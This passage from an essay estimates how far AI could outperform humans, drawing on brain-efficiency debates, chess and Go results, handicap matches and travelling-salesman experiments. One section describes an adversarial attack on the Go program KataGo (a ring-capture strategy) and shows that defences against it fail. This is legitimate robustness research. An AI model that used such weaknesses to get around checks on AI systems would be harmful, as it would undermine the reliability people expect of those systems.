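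Evolution is also unlikely to produce a design unless a series of small, useful steps leads to it. No animal has wheels for limbs or bones made of steel, as MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) points out, though engineers use both wheels and steel. Evolution has also had little time to adapt brains to the tasks people now face. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or some 200 generations, and delivery vans are much newer.

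A commenter on the sceptical forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* cites a saying that people are only just clever enough to have taken over the world, because if they had been any cleverer they would have done it sooner. This assumes that a lack of ability was what delayed civilisation. But people with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so something else must have mattered too.

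None of this shows how much better a less constrained brain would be, since larger brains may bring diminishing returns. François Chollet, creator of the neural-network software Keras, raised this possibility in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, arguing that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. (An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems.) MIRI replies that the same reasoning would show that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. It also points to fossils showing that our ancestors' brains kept growing over the last few million years. Each extra gram of brain requires more food, so growth should stop once another gram is no longer worth the extra food. MIRI infers that the value of an extra gram was rising, presumably because brains were making better use of it.

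The inference is reasonable, but it measures value by surviving children rather than by better plans, and larger brains may have become easier to feed. Comparisons with other species suggest that size alone adds little ability. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* puts the human neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, at about 20 billion neurons, and that of the long-finned pilot whale at about 37 billion. Elephants have roughly three times as many neurons in total as people do. Either organisation and learning matter far more than size, or whales use their neurons for tasks that people don't face.

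### Whether the brain is already close to the limit

If the brain were close to what physics allows, machines would have less room to improve on it. Cannell argues that it is close, at least to the limit for a conventional computer using the same power. He starts from Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 0.02 electronvolts. A switch that uses so little is wrong almost half the time. Reducing errors to one in a hundred takes about 0.1 electronvolts, and near-perfect reliability takes about 1 electronvolt.

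Most of a brain is wiring, and a signal has to use roughly this much energy again for every nanometre it travels. Reliable signalling over all the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt. Each synapse, the junction between two neurons, also multiplies the incoming signal by a stored strength. Cannell estimates that multiplying with eight-bit precision takes around 100,000 charged particles, which adds between 0.1 and 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, which would be within roughly a factor of ten of the minimum.

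He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a computer chip switches. But power rises with speed, and a brain as fast as a chip would need about 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the sun. A slow brain can use its small energy supply to maintain an enormous memory instead. Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, describes the brain as "severely limited" by its materials, with "feeble" neurons that carry little information and a lot of noise. The two views are compatible, because a brain can make excellent use of poor components.

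*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that most of this energy use is due to engineering, not physics. When a computer erases a bit, it can in principle recover most of the energy that represents the bit. The physical minimum for multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's method needs about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

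In the discussion below that post, Cannell replies that he meant conventional computers, which lose all the energy in each bit, and should have said so every time. He adds that hardly anyone is working on the alternative. He has a point about wiring in today's machines. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that a chip can use about 64,000 times as much energy to fetch two numbers from memory as to add them.

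Even if Cannell is right about conventional hardware, his result concerns energy, and human tasks rarely require a machine to run on the brain's 20 watts. OpenAI paid to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, even though the training took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 5,700 years. Low efficiency makes machines expensive and limits how many of them can run, but it doesn't lower the best score they can reach. Cannell denies believing that AI can't go far beyond human level.

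He also leaves out the methods of reasoning that people learn, and he thinks the case that brains are inefficient is quite strong for newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. Most of the tasks in this report are similarly new. His best evidence for efficient processing comes from vision, where a brain recognises a complex scene in a tenth of a second to a second, using perhaps a dozen to a hundred steps. Animals have been under pressure to see well for hundreds of millions of years, so it would be surprising if brains were as close to the limit at contract law as they are at vision.

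One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* therefore gives algorithms priority over hardware. In the discussion of *How Smart Are Humans?*, its author says that nobody knows how close the brain's algorithms are to the best possible ones. If they are close, machines could still improve by using more memory, data and computing, but not by finding much better algorithms.

### Speed, memory and copying

According to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in summary by AI Impacts, neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can run at two billion cycles a second. An AI model needs a huge number of operations to produce a single word, so it doesn't think ten million times faster than a person. But *The Problem* says that current systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than anyone can.

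Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power:

- faster input and output (a language model can read several books in seconds);
- faster internal processing;
- a larger working memory and more capacity to memorise;
- the ability to move to different hardware;
- exact copying, including everything the system has learned;
- fast sharing of experience between copies.

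A delivery system could use records of every past round in the town to plan the next. If one copy of the system found that a certain gate stays locked until nine, every other copy could use that information immediately. The system also wouldn't have to start again, as a new driver does when an experienced one retires.

However, Genewein and colleagues note that seeing someone else's decisions in a shared record is not always enough to learn how to make them. A log may show that a driver waited outside a house for five minutes, but not what would have happened if she had driven on. Genewein and colleagues also mention Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has helped people by forcing them to form compact models of the world and of each other. A machine with fast connections might never need to form such models. Training on human data seems to give machines some of them, but Genewein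 and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough.

More speed doesn't always mean better answers. Suppose a perfect simulation of the best dispatcher has the usual ten minutes to plan a round before the van leaves. If it runs a thousand times faster than she does, it has about a week to think, and at a million times faster it has 19 years. A week would probably produce a better round than ten minutes, but once the simulation had found the quickest round, more time would add nothing. On a harder problem, extra time might not help either if the solution depended on an idea the dispatcher would never have.

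Fast thinking also can't shorten the time spent waiting. If a project takes 100 days, of which 80 go on thinking and 20 on waiting for experiments, thinking ten times faster reduces it to 28 days. Thinking a thousand times faster reduces it to 20.08 days, and infinitely fast thinking to 20. In general,

speed-up of the project = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s),

where w is the share of the time spent waiting and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. With w at one fifth, the project can never go more than five times faster.

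The formula applies only if the mix of work stays the same. MIRI guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress in AI might be fifty times faster. With a fixed mix, that would mean researchers now spend just under 2 per cent of their time waiting, which looks low for a field that runs long experiments. But MIRI expects the researchers to switch to smaller, quicker experiments. Better thinking can also reduce waiting. A team that needed half as many experiments would wait 10 days instead of 20, which would double the maximum speed-up to ten. In work of this kind, choosing experiments well could matter more than any further increase in thinking speed.

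Adding more minds has limits too. In the game Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. MIRI attributes the small benefit from so much extra brainpower to the slowness of human speech, which would be less of a problem for machines. But a simpler reason may be that a weaker player's suggestion adds nothing when someone stronger has already seen a better move. A thousand identical copies of one player might all overlook the same move, however quickly they talked. Copying helps most when the work divides into separate parts, such as planning rounds for a thousand towns.

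### Culture and individual minds

Chollet's main objection is that people owe their achievements more to civilisation than to their brains. He points out that a gifted person 10,000 years ago couldn't read, knew a language of perhaps fewer than 5,000 words and met few intellectual challenges. He thinks a machine with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body today, would probably achieve no more than a smart contemporary. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes using technology.

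*How Smart Are Humans?* offers the hypothesis that people may be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, but have an inborn capacity for complex language, which lets them exchange ideas and build up knowledge over generations. If so, the enormous difference between what people and chimpanzees achieve comes largely from gaining that capacity, a single step that can't be repeated. The post concludes that we might then get "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

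The direct evidence is poor. Both Chollet and the forum post cite children who grew up without human company and never caught up. The best-known case is Genie, who spent her first 13 years in isolation but was also severely abused, so nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the lack of language. MIRI adds that the visual part of the brain doesn't develop properly without light in childhood either. Brains evolved where there was always light and children grew up among people, so their development could come to depend on both. The fact that a brain needs other people to develop therefore doesn't show how much of its ability comes from them.

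The hypothesis could still be true, and it would weaken one popular argument. If language explains most of the difference between people and chimpanzees, that difference doesn't show that a somewhat better brain brings enormous gains. But the hypothesis wouldn't put machines at a disadvantage. A commenter on the post points out that it is hard to train a student to the level of an exceptional expert, whereas a machine can simply copy the expert. The post's author agrees that AI would have large advantages of this kind even with human-like intelligence, and argues only that such systems would be easier to control than a single overwhelming intellect. The broad claim would hold whether machines outperformed people through individual brilliance or through a better culture.

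Machines can also sometimes do without human culture. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, started in 2017 with only the rules of Go and played against itself. Within three days it had surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. MIRI sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning. One reason for doubt is that a program can work out the exact result of any move in Go from the rules, while a medical researcher has to give a drug to patients to find out what it does. Much of human culture records the results of experiments like these, which a machine would have to read about or repeat.

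Cultural progress is evidence of headroom above human performance. MIRI remarks that someone in 1517 wouldn't have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People now cool houses much better with much the same brains, so the best performance in 1517 was far below what was physically possible. The same is probably true of many tasks today. But the improvement took centuries of experiments, and an optimiser with only the information available in 1517 might not have got much further than the people of the time.

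### The range of human ability

Chollet also argues that if brains determined how well people solve problems, those with the highest IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't do. MIRI answers that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. We would see the same Einstein whether or not a brain that much larger or faster could achieve extraordinary things, so his career is weak evidence about whether it could.

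Eliezer Yudkowsky has drawn a scale of intelligence on which the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point, with chimpanzees and mice far below them. MIRI's reply to Chollet gives a genetic reason to think people are so alike. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the separate genes strongly. Complex abilities must therefore be nearly universal in a species, and differences between people come from minor variations on the same design.

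AI Impacts finds a wide range of human ability when it looks at performance instead. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often achieved at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. AI also took decades to get from weak to top human play in several board games, which is evidence against a very narrow human range.

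The two pictures may both be right, since one concerns how brains are built and the other what they achieve. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 essay, suggests several ways to reconcile them. One is that brains evolved for other purposes and so play chess inefficiently, much as a powerful gaming computer would do sums inefficiently if its owner had to build a calculator out of blocks inside a game. Small differences in how well people use their brains could then produce large differences in play. Another is that evolution found a design for intelligence in humans that scaled well, as it did for size in whales, so most of the variation in intelligence among all animals could lie among humans.

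AI Impacts explains why a wide range of human ability shows little about how hard it is to go further. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, some of which impair the brain, so people would differ in ability whether or not brains were easy to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't show how to make it better. AI Impacts also says that its evidence is about levels of ability below the best humans and does not address how far ability could extend above them.

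Yudkowsky's scale puts the village idiot close to Einstein and leaves plenty of space above Einstein, but it doesn't show that any mind could fill that space, or that a better mind would do much better at a given task. The width of the human range at a task doesn't determine how much headroom there is. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, though people range from small children who lose every game to adults who play perfectly. Most adults can repeat about five to nine digits after hearing them once, a narrow range, but a cheap computer can store billions.

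## Board games: how far people are from the best possible play

We can compare people with perfect play in a few solved games, such as draughts. Nobody has fully solved chess or Go, so the evidence there comes from ratings, error counts and handicap games.

### Solving a game by working backwards

In a game without chance or hidden information, every position has a value. It is a win, a loss or a draw for the player to move, assuming that neither side makes a mistake from then on. The rules give the value of every final position, and the other values follow from these:

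- a position is a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent;
- it is a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent;
- otherwise it is a draw.

A computer can therefore start with the final positions and work backwards. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) did this for checkers, the form of draughts played on an 8 × 8 board. Their program began with all positions that have one piece on the board, which are wins for whoever owns the piece. From a position with two pieces, play either reaches a one-piece position with a known value or repeats endlessly, which is a draw. The program then did the same for positions with three pieces, four pieces and so on up to ten. The finished table contains 39 trillion positions.

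Checkers starts with 24 pieces and has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to list. So a second program searched forwards from the start until it reached positions in the table. It could skip nearly all positions because proving that White can at least draw requires only one good reply to each of Black's moves. The search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million, and proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

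A game is "strongly solved" if the value of every possible position is known. It is "weakly solved" if there is a known strategy that secures the best result from the normal start. For some games, mathematicians have proved who wins without finding a winning strategy. Epstein (2022), in *Playing for More than the Win*, points out that a game announced as solved has usually been solved only weakly, as checkers was. A player who follows the proof can never lose, but the proof doesn't necessarily show how to beat an opponent who makes mistakes.

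### Checkers and chess endings

Marion Tinsley, the greatest checkers player in history, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Checkers is a draw when both sides play perfectly, so a perfect opponent could have beaten him only when he made a losing mistake. His record suggests that he seldom did, which left little room for anyone to play better. He probably made a few more such mistakes that his human opponents failed to exploit.

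Tinsley narrowly won a title match against Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, and illness forced him to withdraw from the rematch in 1994. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Chinook was much stronger than every human player by 1996. But even a perfect program would gain little against someone who played like Tinsley, because nearly all their games would be draws.

Human theory of checkers was good too. Grandmasters had believed for decades that the game was a draw, and when the researchers compared published human analysis with the main lines of play, they found only unimportant errors in the analysis. One exception, shown in Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, is a position that masters had considered a win for White for 97 years, until Chinook refuted this in under a second.

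Chess endings give a different impression. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess program Belle, calculated a complete table for the ending of king and queen against king and rook. Textbooks treated this ending as a routine win for the queen. Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, bet that he could win it against Belle, which defended using the table. Perfect play would have won in about thirty moves. Browne's first attempt was a draw because he did not win within the fifty moves that the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again from another position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

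There were only four pieces on the board, and Browne had expected to win easily. But practice did help him, so some of the gap between his play and the best possible play came from a lack of good teaching material, which the table then provided.

Later tables made it possible to check many more players. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) took positions with at most six pieces from a large database of games and counted a move as an error only if it changed the true value of the position, for example from a win to a draw. Amateurs often made such errors, and even the best players in the world made them at a non-trivial rate. People have studied these endings for centuries, and chess textbooks cover them at length.

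The contrast with checkers may partly reflect the choice of positions. Tinsley's record comes from games that began at or near the usual start, where a good player can avoid difficult positions, whereas Browne had to play one difficult ending. Checkers has difficult endings too, including a ten-piece position in which the winning side needs 279 moves, counting both players' moves, to force the win. Tinsley might have played such endings badly, but that would hardly ever have changed the result of a game.

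### What chess ratings measure

Comparisons between people and chess programs mostly use Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Players with equal ratings expect half a point each. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76. With a lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99. The weaker player would get about one point from a hundred games, for instance by drawing two and losing the rest.

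The best chess programs are now rated roughly 830 points above the best people. The forum post *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* gives a rating of 3640 for Stockfish 17, a leading program, while Hindustan Times' *Total Chess 2026* (2026) gives 2805.6 for Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human. The comparison is rough because programs are rated on games against each other and hardly ever play people on equal terms.

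A rating measures a player's strength relative to other players, not distance from perfect play. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. At tic-tac-toe, careful adults would have the same rating as a perfect player. Most experts expect perfect play in chess to lead to a draw, so chess ratings probably have a ceiling too.

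A program that drew 99 of 100 games against a perfect player and lost the other would score 0.495 per game, which corresponds to a rating only 3.5 points below the perfect player's. The best programs draw most of their games with each other from the normal starting position, and some observers think they could already draw with a perfect player most of the time. The gap between people and perfect play on this scale is little more than the 800 points if those observers are right, and larger if they are wrong.

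Chess programs kept improving well past the human level. Stockfish 8, the best program of 2016, had a rating of 3378, more than 500 points above Carlsen's current one. Stockfish 17 is rated 262 points higher than Stockfish 8, which implies a score of about 82 per cent against it. But Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, reports that chess algorithms gained only 30 to 60 points each time computing power doubled. At that rate, gaining 800 points through hardware alone would take between 13 and 27 doublings, or roughly 10,000 to 100 million times as much computing. Programmers avoided much of this extra computing by finding better algorithms.

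### Errors in championship games

Another way to estimate headroom is to have a strong program check human games move by move. Chess programs measure a player's advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The loss from a move is the program's evaluation of the best move minus its evaluation of the move played. Averaging these losses over a game gives the average centipawn loss. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) applied this method to about 25,000 moves from world championship matches between 1910 and 2018.

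*Understanding Average Centipawn Loss In Chess*, a post on Chess.com, puts the average loss for the best grandmasters at 10 to 20 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) per move. Over forty moves, that adds up to four to eight pawns, enough to lose any game against an opponent who made no errors. Games between two grandmasters often end in a draw because both make errors of about the same size.

The average has several weaknesses. *Game Intelligence* (2023) notes that losing centipawns in a winning position is very different from losing the same number in an equal one. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* points out that a player can also improve their average by prolonging a drawn game with easy moves.

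Mehmet Ismail has analysed every world chess championship match since 1886 and counts missed points, or how much of the expected result a player's errors gave away. Chessdom's *Chess Twitter* (2024) reports that early champions and challengers missed more than one point per game on average, and that this number has since fallen considerably. ChessBase's *Discussion about the level of play at the World Championship match in Singapore* puts it at 0.4 for the first twelve games of the 2024 match between Ding Liren and Dommaraju Gukesh. Chessdom calls the 2024 match the most accurate title match ever, while ChessBase ranks it second, behind Kasparov against Anand in 1995.

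If we take the 0.4 at face value, a player would score an estimated 0.1 points per game against an opponent who never erred, because the player starts with an expected half point, loses 0.4 through errors and gains nothing from the opponent's play. The ratings imply a score of only about 0.01 per game against Stockfish 17. One likely reason for the difference is that a human opponent sets easier problems than a top program does, so a champion would make more errors against the program.

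The low error counts are also partly due to computers. Top players can now quickly play twenty opening moves that they have checked with a program beforehand, according to The Indian Express' *Candidates Tournament* (2026). If half the moves of a forty-move game were flawless for this reason, the average error on the other half would be twice the average for the whole game. Some researchers leave out the first fifteen moves to avoid this problem. Part of the improvement since 1886 therefore comes from people using computers, which is a different baseline from people alone.

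Top chess players still make serious mistakes. In 2026 Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa, one of the world's leading players, had a winning endgame but let his opponent checkmate him in one move, Hindustan Times reports. In that year's world championship match, Gukesh lost the fifth game after miscalculating an endgame, as Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) recounts.

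All these counts assume that the program's evaluations are correct, but they may not be outside the endgame tables. The Spectator describes a position that Stockfish evaluated as an almost certain win for White, although another program, Leela Chess Zero, had found a defence. Stockfish presumably misses some human errors and counts some sound moves as errors.

### Games with a handicap

Handicap matches, in which the program gives "odds" by starting without one of its pieces, are a more practical test of the gap between people and programs. Most recent matches use versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free program built on published ideas from Google DeepMind. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers. Most of the results come from Kaufman or the Leela project, but the games are public on the chess site Lichess.

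In March 2024, an ordinary version of Leela played the grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights, winning two games, losing six and drawing two. In December 2024, a new network that Leela's developers had trained specially for such games played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, with the same handicap. It won six games, lost one and drew seven. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement since the Navara match to the specially trained network. In another match, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move, the program won 14 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, lost two and drew two, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

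A program needs special training to play well from a lost position. Every move there loses against a perfect opponent, so all moves have the same value, and the program has no basis for choosing one that would confuse a human. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* describes how its author, rated 1300, beat a Stockfish that had started without its queen.

With the specialised networks, Leela beats even the world's best players in fast games when it starts without a knight or a rook. In January 2025 Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, scored half a point out of nine against Leela with an extra knight and three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, as Kaufman reports in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best fast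 players, lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. Nakamura drew a match of even faster games in which Leela started without a queen.

In slow games people do much better. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, had an extra knight and an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move. He won two games, lost one and drew five. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 event played at rook odds, with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. Leela, which moved within seconds, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. Prize money for wins and draws gave the players a reason to try hard. But many were teenagers who were improving quickly, so their ratings probably understated their strength.

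From these games Kaufman estimates that, in slow chess, a player rated 2400 who starts with an extra rook would score about half the points against the program, as would a player rated 2600 who starts with an extra knight. Carlsen is rated about 2800, so with an extra knight he could expect about three quarters of the points in slow games, though he would probably lose most of the fast ones. Kaufman also estimates that humans played about 600 rating points better in the slow rook-odds games than in the fast ones. Much of the program's advantage in fast games therefore comes from its speed, and the slow games are better evidence of how good its moves are.

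The latest published results are from fast games. In early 2026 Kaufman offered 300 dollars to the first strong titled player who could win a 30-game series in which Leela played without its queen and the human without the queen's knight. Leela scored more than 86 per cent in about the first 300 games, against one grandmaster and several international masters. Kaufman then allowed three minutes per game plus one second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the only master or grandmaster to finish ahead was Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, who won by 20 points to 14 after losing more games than he won on his first day. Beating Leela took more than seventy moves on average, so one extra second per move helped the human players a lot. Kaufman is sure that Leela's results would get worse with every minute added.

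In the first section, a forum participant asked whether any chess program could beat an average player who had an extra queen. The answer is now clearly yes, at least in fast games. Before these networks existed, the answer seemed to be no, based on an estimate from ratings. A pawn is worth roughly 200 rating points, so playing without a queen might lower a program's rating by 2,000, from 3500 to the 1500 of a club player. But by January 2025, Leela had scored about 81 per cent without a queen in 446 games, with one minute per player, against opponents rated above 3000 on Lichess, who are among the site's fastest players. The estimate fails because the value of a queen depends on how well the opponent can use it.

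Greater skill can therefore make up for a missing knight against most masters, and for a much larger handicap in fast games. But a grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time would surely still win.

These matches give a lower limit on headroom, because the best possible player would do at least as well against people as Leela does. They also show that the best strategy against people differs from the best play in theory. In the rook games in Jerusalem, nobody who scored below 97 per cent on Lichess's accuracy scale beat Leela, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponent made an oversight. Some people have this skill too. ChessBase notes that when Carlsen departs from the computer's preferred move, his opponents tend to make more mistakes than other players' opponents do.

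### Familiar ideas in chess, new ones in Go

Machines clearly outplay people at chess, but they seem to do so mostly in ways that people understand. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in less than a day by playing against itself, and it arrived at many of the openings that people had played for centuries. Researchers who examined its network found quantities that correspond to human concepts, such as the difference in material between the two sides. Experts can explain the point of most of its moves. Like a good human player, it controls the centre, protects its king and restricts the other side's pieces, but it does these things more effectively and makes fewer mistakes.

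Some people infer from this that a superhuman machine's advice in other fields would also be recognisable, only better. Whether the machine has better ideas or fewer lapses makes little difference to the headroom in chess. A chess game is long, and one serious mistake can lose it, so a player with familiar ideas and very few lapses can score 99 per cent against the world champion. On a task where the final score is the sum of many small steps, the same reduction in errors might raise the score by only a few per cent.

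In Go, machines did find new ideas. AlphaGo learned from about 30 million positions played by human experts, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, four games to one. Its most famous move, move 37 of the second game, was a "shoulder hit" (a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone) on the fifth line from the edge. Go teachers recommended shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that some spectators thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The stone later proved valuable in the middle of the board.

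AlphaGo won that game, but a single move can't show how far human play was from perfection. The training of AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, is better evidence. Silver says that during its 40-day training run, the program discovered the standard corner sequences that players had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for previously unknown ones. Professionals now study and play these new sequences. So some of what the best players had believed about Go was wrong, or at least inferior, and they learned this only from a stronger player. Dharna and colleagues also cite a 2023 study which found that human play had improved since AlphaGo, so people have closed part of the gap.

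In Go, the weaker player can receive odds by placing extra stones on the board before the game begins. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to the Chinese program Fine Art despite starting with two extra stones. Lee Sedol played three games against the South Korean program HanDol in December 2019. He won the first with two extra stones, lost the second on equal terms, and lost the third with two extra stones. Go players usually say that a top professional needs two or three stones against the best current programs. That estimate depends largely on informal games and may be out of date.

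A handicap of two or three stones amounts to two or three full ranks among amateurs. As in chess, the handicap measures the distance to the best programs, which are not perfect. Go has up to 3³⁶¹ arrangements of stones, a number with 173 digits, so there is no prospect of a complete table.

### How long programs took to pass people

Chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion. Grace finds similarly gradual progress in other games, although backgammon took only about two decades. Go took nearly five decades, counting from the late 1960s, when the first programs could beat only complete beginners. Progress in Go was much faster at the end. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015, Lee five months later and Ke Jie in May 2017.

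These numbers depend on when one starts counting and what one includes. AlphaGo Zero passed the human level within three days of training, but only because of decades of work by programmers and chip designers.

In *The Problem*, MIRI claimed that once AI can do a task at all, it almost immediately vastly outperforms every human at it. Critics replied that this had been false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and that it holds for Go only if playing Go "at all" means beating one of the world's thousand best professionals. A contributor to the text agreed that the wording was exaggerated and proposed the weaker claim that people usually can't keep up for more than a handful of years after machines become competitive with professionals.

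Go fits the weaker version well, since AlphaGo beat Ke Jie less than two years after it beat Fan Hui. Chess fits it badly, since several grandmasters had already lost to computers by 1989, but Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 1997, and the best people still had a realistic chance for roughly another decade. The disagreement matters mainly to people who want to know how long society would live with machines of roughly human ability before much better ones arrived.

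It has less bearing on headroom, because the width of the human range doesn't determine how much room there is above it. Chess ratings allow a rough comparison of the two. A beginner might be rated 800, about 2,000 points below Carlsen, and the best program is rated about 800 points above him. MIRI's underlying point, that skilled people are not close to the top of the possible range, is right about chess, but the known gap above the best human is less than half the gap between him and a beginner.

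### Attacks on KataGo

Programs that easily beat professionals can still lose to much weaker opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs can beat the attacker.

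The attacker's most successful method is to build a small group of stones, let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then slowly surround that ring from outside. KataGo keeps evaluating the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and the attacker captures a large part of the board.

People can do this too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023 without help from a computer during play. A top professional who had never heard of the method would have lost almost every game to the same program. So whether KataGo is better than the best humans depends on whether they have been able to study its weaknesses. Pelrine also had help before play, because a computer search had found the method.

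A perfect player would save the ring, as many amateurs would, so the attacks show that better play than KataGo's is possible, not that people were closer to perfect play than anyone had thought. They also weaken the inference that a player with better results on average plays better in every position. KataGo learned mainly by playing copies of itself, which rarely build such rings, so it got little practice with them. The proof for checkers rules out surprises of this kind because it contains an adequate reply to every move an opponent can make.

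The weakness has been hard to fix. KataGo's developers added positions from the attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against this improved version and won 91 per cent of the games. They also tested two other defences. New attackers won 81 per cent of games against a program trained in turn with an attacker over several rounds, and 78 per cent against one with a different kind of neural network. The defences worked against some of the older attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained against it.

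## Optimisation problems: how much better than human solutions is possible

Handicap games give only a lower limit on how much better than humans a player could be at chess and Go. For some optimisation problems, mathematicians can also set an upper limit by proving that no solution scores better than a certain value.

### Proven limits

Suppose a dispatcher wants the shortest possible delivery round. The dispatcher can draw a circle centred on the depot and one centred on each address, all small enough that no two overlap. Any round has to run from the edge of each circle to its centre and out again, which takes at least twice the radius. If the radii add up to 50 km, every round is at least 100 km long. This minimum doesn't depend on how the round is found, so it applies to every optimiser, including those that nobody has invented yet.

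The optimality gap is the difference between a solution's score and a proven limit of this kind. If the dispatcher's round is 105 km long, the gap is 5 km. No method can save more than those 5 km, which are 4.8 per cent of her round. In general,

largest possible saving = (length of the round − proven minimum) ÷ length of the round.

The true headroom may be smaller than the gap. If the shortest round is actually 104 km, only 1 km of the gap is headroom, and the other 4 km arise because the circle argument sets the minimum too low. Finding a shorter round or proving a higher minimum narrows the gap, and when the two lengths are equal, the round is certainly optimal. A much more refined proof of a minimum length shows that the tour of 1,904,711 places mentioned earlier is nearly optimal. In 2006, William Cook and colleagues closed the gap completely for an 85,900-point problem from the design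 of a computer chip.

A limit holds only for the problem as stated. The 100 km limit assumes that the van visits every address, so a dispatcher might beat it by persuading one customer to collect a parcel from a neighbour. For most company decisions, such as whom to hire, nobody has proved any limit.

### People and the travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest closed tour through a set of points. Psychologists have shown people dots on a page or screen and asked them to draw the tour by eye. *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem* (MacGregor and Ormerod, 1996) used problems with 10 and 20 points. Ten points allow 181,440 different tours and twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶, but computers can find the shortest tour in both cases. The difference in length between a person's tour and the shortest one is therefore exactly how much an optimiser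 could improve on it.

The best human tours in these experiments were on average within 0.75 per cent of the shortest possible. But people who did well on one problem were no more likely than others to do well on the next, so 0.75 per cent is roughly what a group achieves by keeping its best tour each time, and individuals do worse. Other participants later solved the same problems under a rule against backtracking, and their tours were on average 2.7 per cent too long with 10 points and 8.2 per cent too long with 20. The rule probably accounts for part of the extra length.

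More points don't necessarily make a problem harder. The shortest tour always visits the outermost points in their order around the edge, and people mostly do the same, so the real choices involve the points inside the boundary. MacGregor and Ormerod therefore tested whether the difficulty comes from these interior points. Most points in a large random problem lie inside, so large problems are usually harder anyway.

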